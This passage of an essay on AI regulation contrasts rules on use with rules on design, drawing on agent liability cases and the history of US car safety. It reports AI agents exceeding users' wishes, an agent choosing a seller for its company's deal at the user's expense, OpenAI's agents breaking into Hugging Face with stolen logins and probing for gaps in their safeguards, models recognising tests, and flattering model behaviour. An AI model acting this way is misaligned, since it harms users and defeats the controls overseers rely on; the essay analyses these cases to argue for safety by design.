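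The argument for regulating use alone works best when there is a guilty user. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) call this the "bad tool problem", in which AI lets malicious people do harm faster and at larger scale. They contrast it with the "errant tool problem", in which an agent exceeds its user's wishes. One shopping agent, for example, bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including taxes and fees. The user's request was legal, and punishing him would not make the next agent behave better.

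When a human representative exceeds instructions, the law can make that person pay. Riedl and Desai describe someone who is allowed to spend $100 on sending a document, spends $150, and may then owe the extra $50. An AI agent has no money and can't be deterred by a penalty, so the loss falls on the user, the seller or one of the companies behind the agent. A rule against using AI for crimes doesn't help a court decide which of them should bear the loss.

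Riedl and Desai don't think this problem is out of control, at least in online shopping. Banks can often reverse a mistaken card payment, and sellers' systems check a buyer's identity and ability to pay. They also expect training to make agents increasingly unlikely to respond to a harmless request with a plan that openly harms anyone. This is fairly reassuring for a purchase such as eggs. But reversing a payment can move the loss to the seller, and a bank transfer to a fraudster is much harder to undo. Identity checks can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly with other people's login details. That break-in doesn't show how often such checks would fail in a shop, though.

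Riedl and Desai add a case in which the user might never notice the harm. Someone asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds one for $425 and another for $450, and buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user stays within budget and may be satisfied. A human agent who did this would breach a duty of loyalty, but a law aimed at users would not address the agent's conduct.

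Defenders of existing law can reply that it includes much more than criminal law. Negligence and product liability law apply to careless deployers and makers, with or without AI, and the Raine and Benavides cases both depend on them. This is a good reply, but accepting it means regulating more than use, since a claim for defective design is about how a company built its product. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the lawsuits also raise concerns about agents that act against their users' intentions, and that Iowa brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Iowa's claim concerns a danger that can arise before a product has any customers.

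Another weakness of lawsuits is that a company can't pay more than it has, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million. Its owners have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, even if $500 million would remove the risk. Compulsory insurance or safety requirements before release could narrow this gap, though regulators may demand expensive precautions that achieve little.

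When the New York City Council questioned AI companies on 5 October 2026, OpenAI representative Morgan Dwyer said that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can "keep [them] under human control", according to Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026). That standard applies before anybody has used the model, so a law covering only use could not enforce it.

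### How cars became safer

Americans had a similar argument about cars. For decades, safety campaigns concentrated on bad drivers, and many people joked that the most dangerous part of a car was the nut behind the wheel. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that manufacturers were also to blame. He said drivers would always make mistakes, but a mistake was more likely to kill them if the car had a rigid steering column, a hard dashboard and no seat belts. A later government study found that his most famous example, the Chevrolet Corvair, handled no worse than comparable cars of its time, but his general point about design did not depend on the Corvair.

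In 1966 Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for new vehicles. William Haddon, a doctor who became the first head of the responsible agency, thought about crashes much as he would a disease. He divided a crash into what happens before, during and after it, and looked for ways to change the person, the vehicle and the surroundings at each stage. The resulting grid also works for the office whose AI agent might pay a forged bill.

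| | Person | AI system | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | The bookkeeper learns to give clear instructions | The developer trains the agent to ask about changed bank details | The employer sets a spending limit |
| During the payment | She checks large sums | The agent pauses at an unfamiliar account | The bank delays first payments to new accounts |
| After the payment | She reports the fraud quickly | A log records what the agent did | The bank tries to recover the money |

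The narrow claim that AI is safe if users have good sense relies almost entirely on the first column. That column still matters in Haddon's approach, but the office also has several other chances to avoid a loss if the bookkeeper is tired.

American roads became much safer over the last century. Government figures show about 24 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving in 1921, 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2014. The rate rose to about 1.4 in 2021 and had fallen to about 1.3 by 2023. It fell by about 3.2% a year from 1921 to 1966 and by about 3.3% a year from 1966 to 2014, so the trend doesn't support crediting the whole improvement since 1966 to regulation, as people who want stricter rules for AI sometimes do. Progress might have slowed without the new standards, but the trend can't show this.

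Estimates of what each technology does in a crash provide better evidence. In 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the successor to Haddon's agency, estimated that vehicle safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, including 27,621 in 2012 alone. Just under 34,000 people died on the roads that year, so by this estimate the technologies prevented about 45% of the roughly 61,000 deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

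By the same estimate, vehicle safety technologies account for only part of the decline. Without them, the death rate in 2012 would have been about 2.1 per 100 million miles, still far below the 5.5 of 1966. Safer roads, less drunk driving and better emergency medicine probably explain much of the rest. The estimate also assumes that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars, but some economists think drivers take more risks when they feel protected.

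Seat belts accounted for more than half of the lives saved, and they work only if people wear them. In the early 1980s, only about one American in seven did. After states required people to wear them, use eventually rose to about nine in ten. Most of the belt's benefit therefore depended on legislators and drivers as well as engineers.

Car safety is therefore good evidence for one criticism of the popular claim, that changing a product can prevent a large share of the harm even if user error plays a part in nearly every accident. NHTSA once attributed the "critical reason" for 94% of a large sample of crashes to drivers, but warned that this meant only the last failure in the chain of events, not a finding of cause or fault. Someone who read the 94% as the share of deaths that only better driving could prevent would have wrongly concluded that airbags could save few lives.

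### Where the comparison with cars fails

Cars have no goals, so they hit roadside barriers at various speeds and angles but don't look for gaps in them. OpenAI's agents did look for gaps in their barriers, even after the company had closed the ones it knew about. A roadside barrier strong enough for 99% of crashes prevents most of the harm, but a barrier that stops 99% of an agent's attempts may not help much if the agent can keep trying. In 100 independent attempts, the agent has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

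Crash tests are also easier to trust than tests of AI models, because a car, unlike a model, can't learn by itself to recognise a test. Regulators who copied the car industry's methods would therefore need to monitor models in real use as well as in the laboratory.

Car safety also improved because researchers could learn from a terrible number of deaths. With about 34,000 deaths a year, chance alone would typically change the total by less than 200 (roughly its square root), so researchers can detect quite small effects of a new law or a new kind of seat belt. The same method works for common harms from AI, such as bad medical advice or mistaken payments, if companies report them, but not for a catastrophe that might happen once, because nobody can compare the death rates before and after it.

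Faults can also spread faster in chatbots than in cars. Cars with a defective brake reach the roads one at a time, and the manufacturer can often recall the model before most of the brakes have failed. A developer can change a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people in a day, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-4o too flattering. It can also withdraw the change within days, far faster than a recall, but only if somebody notices the fault.
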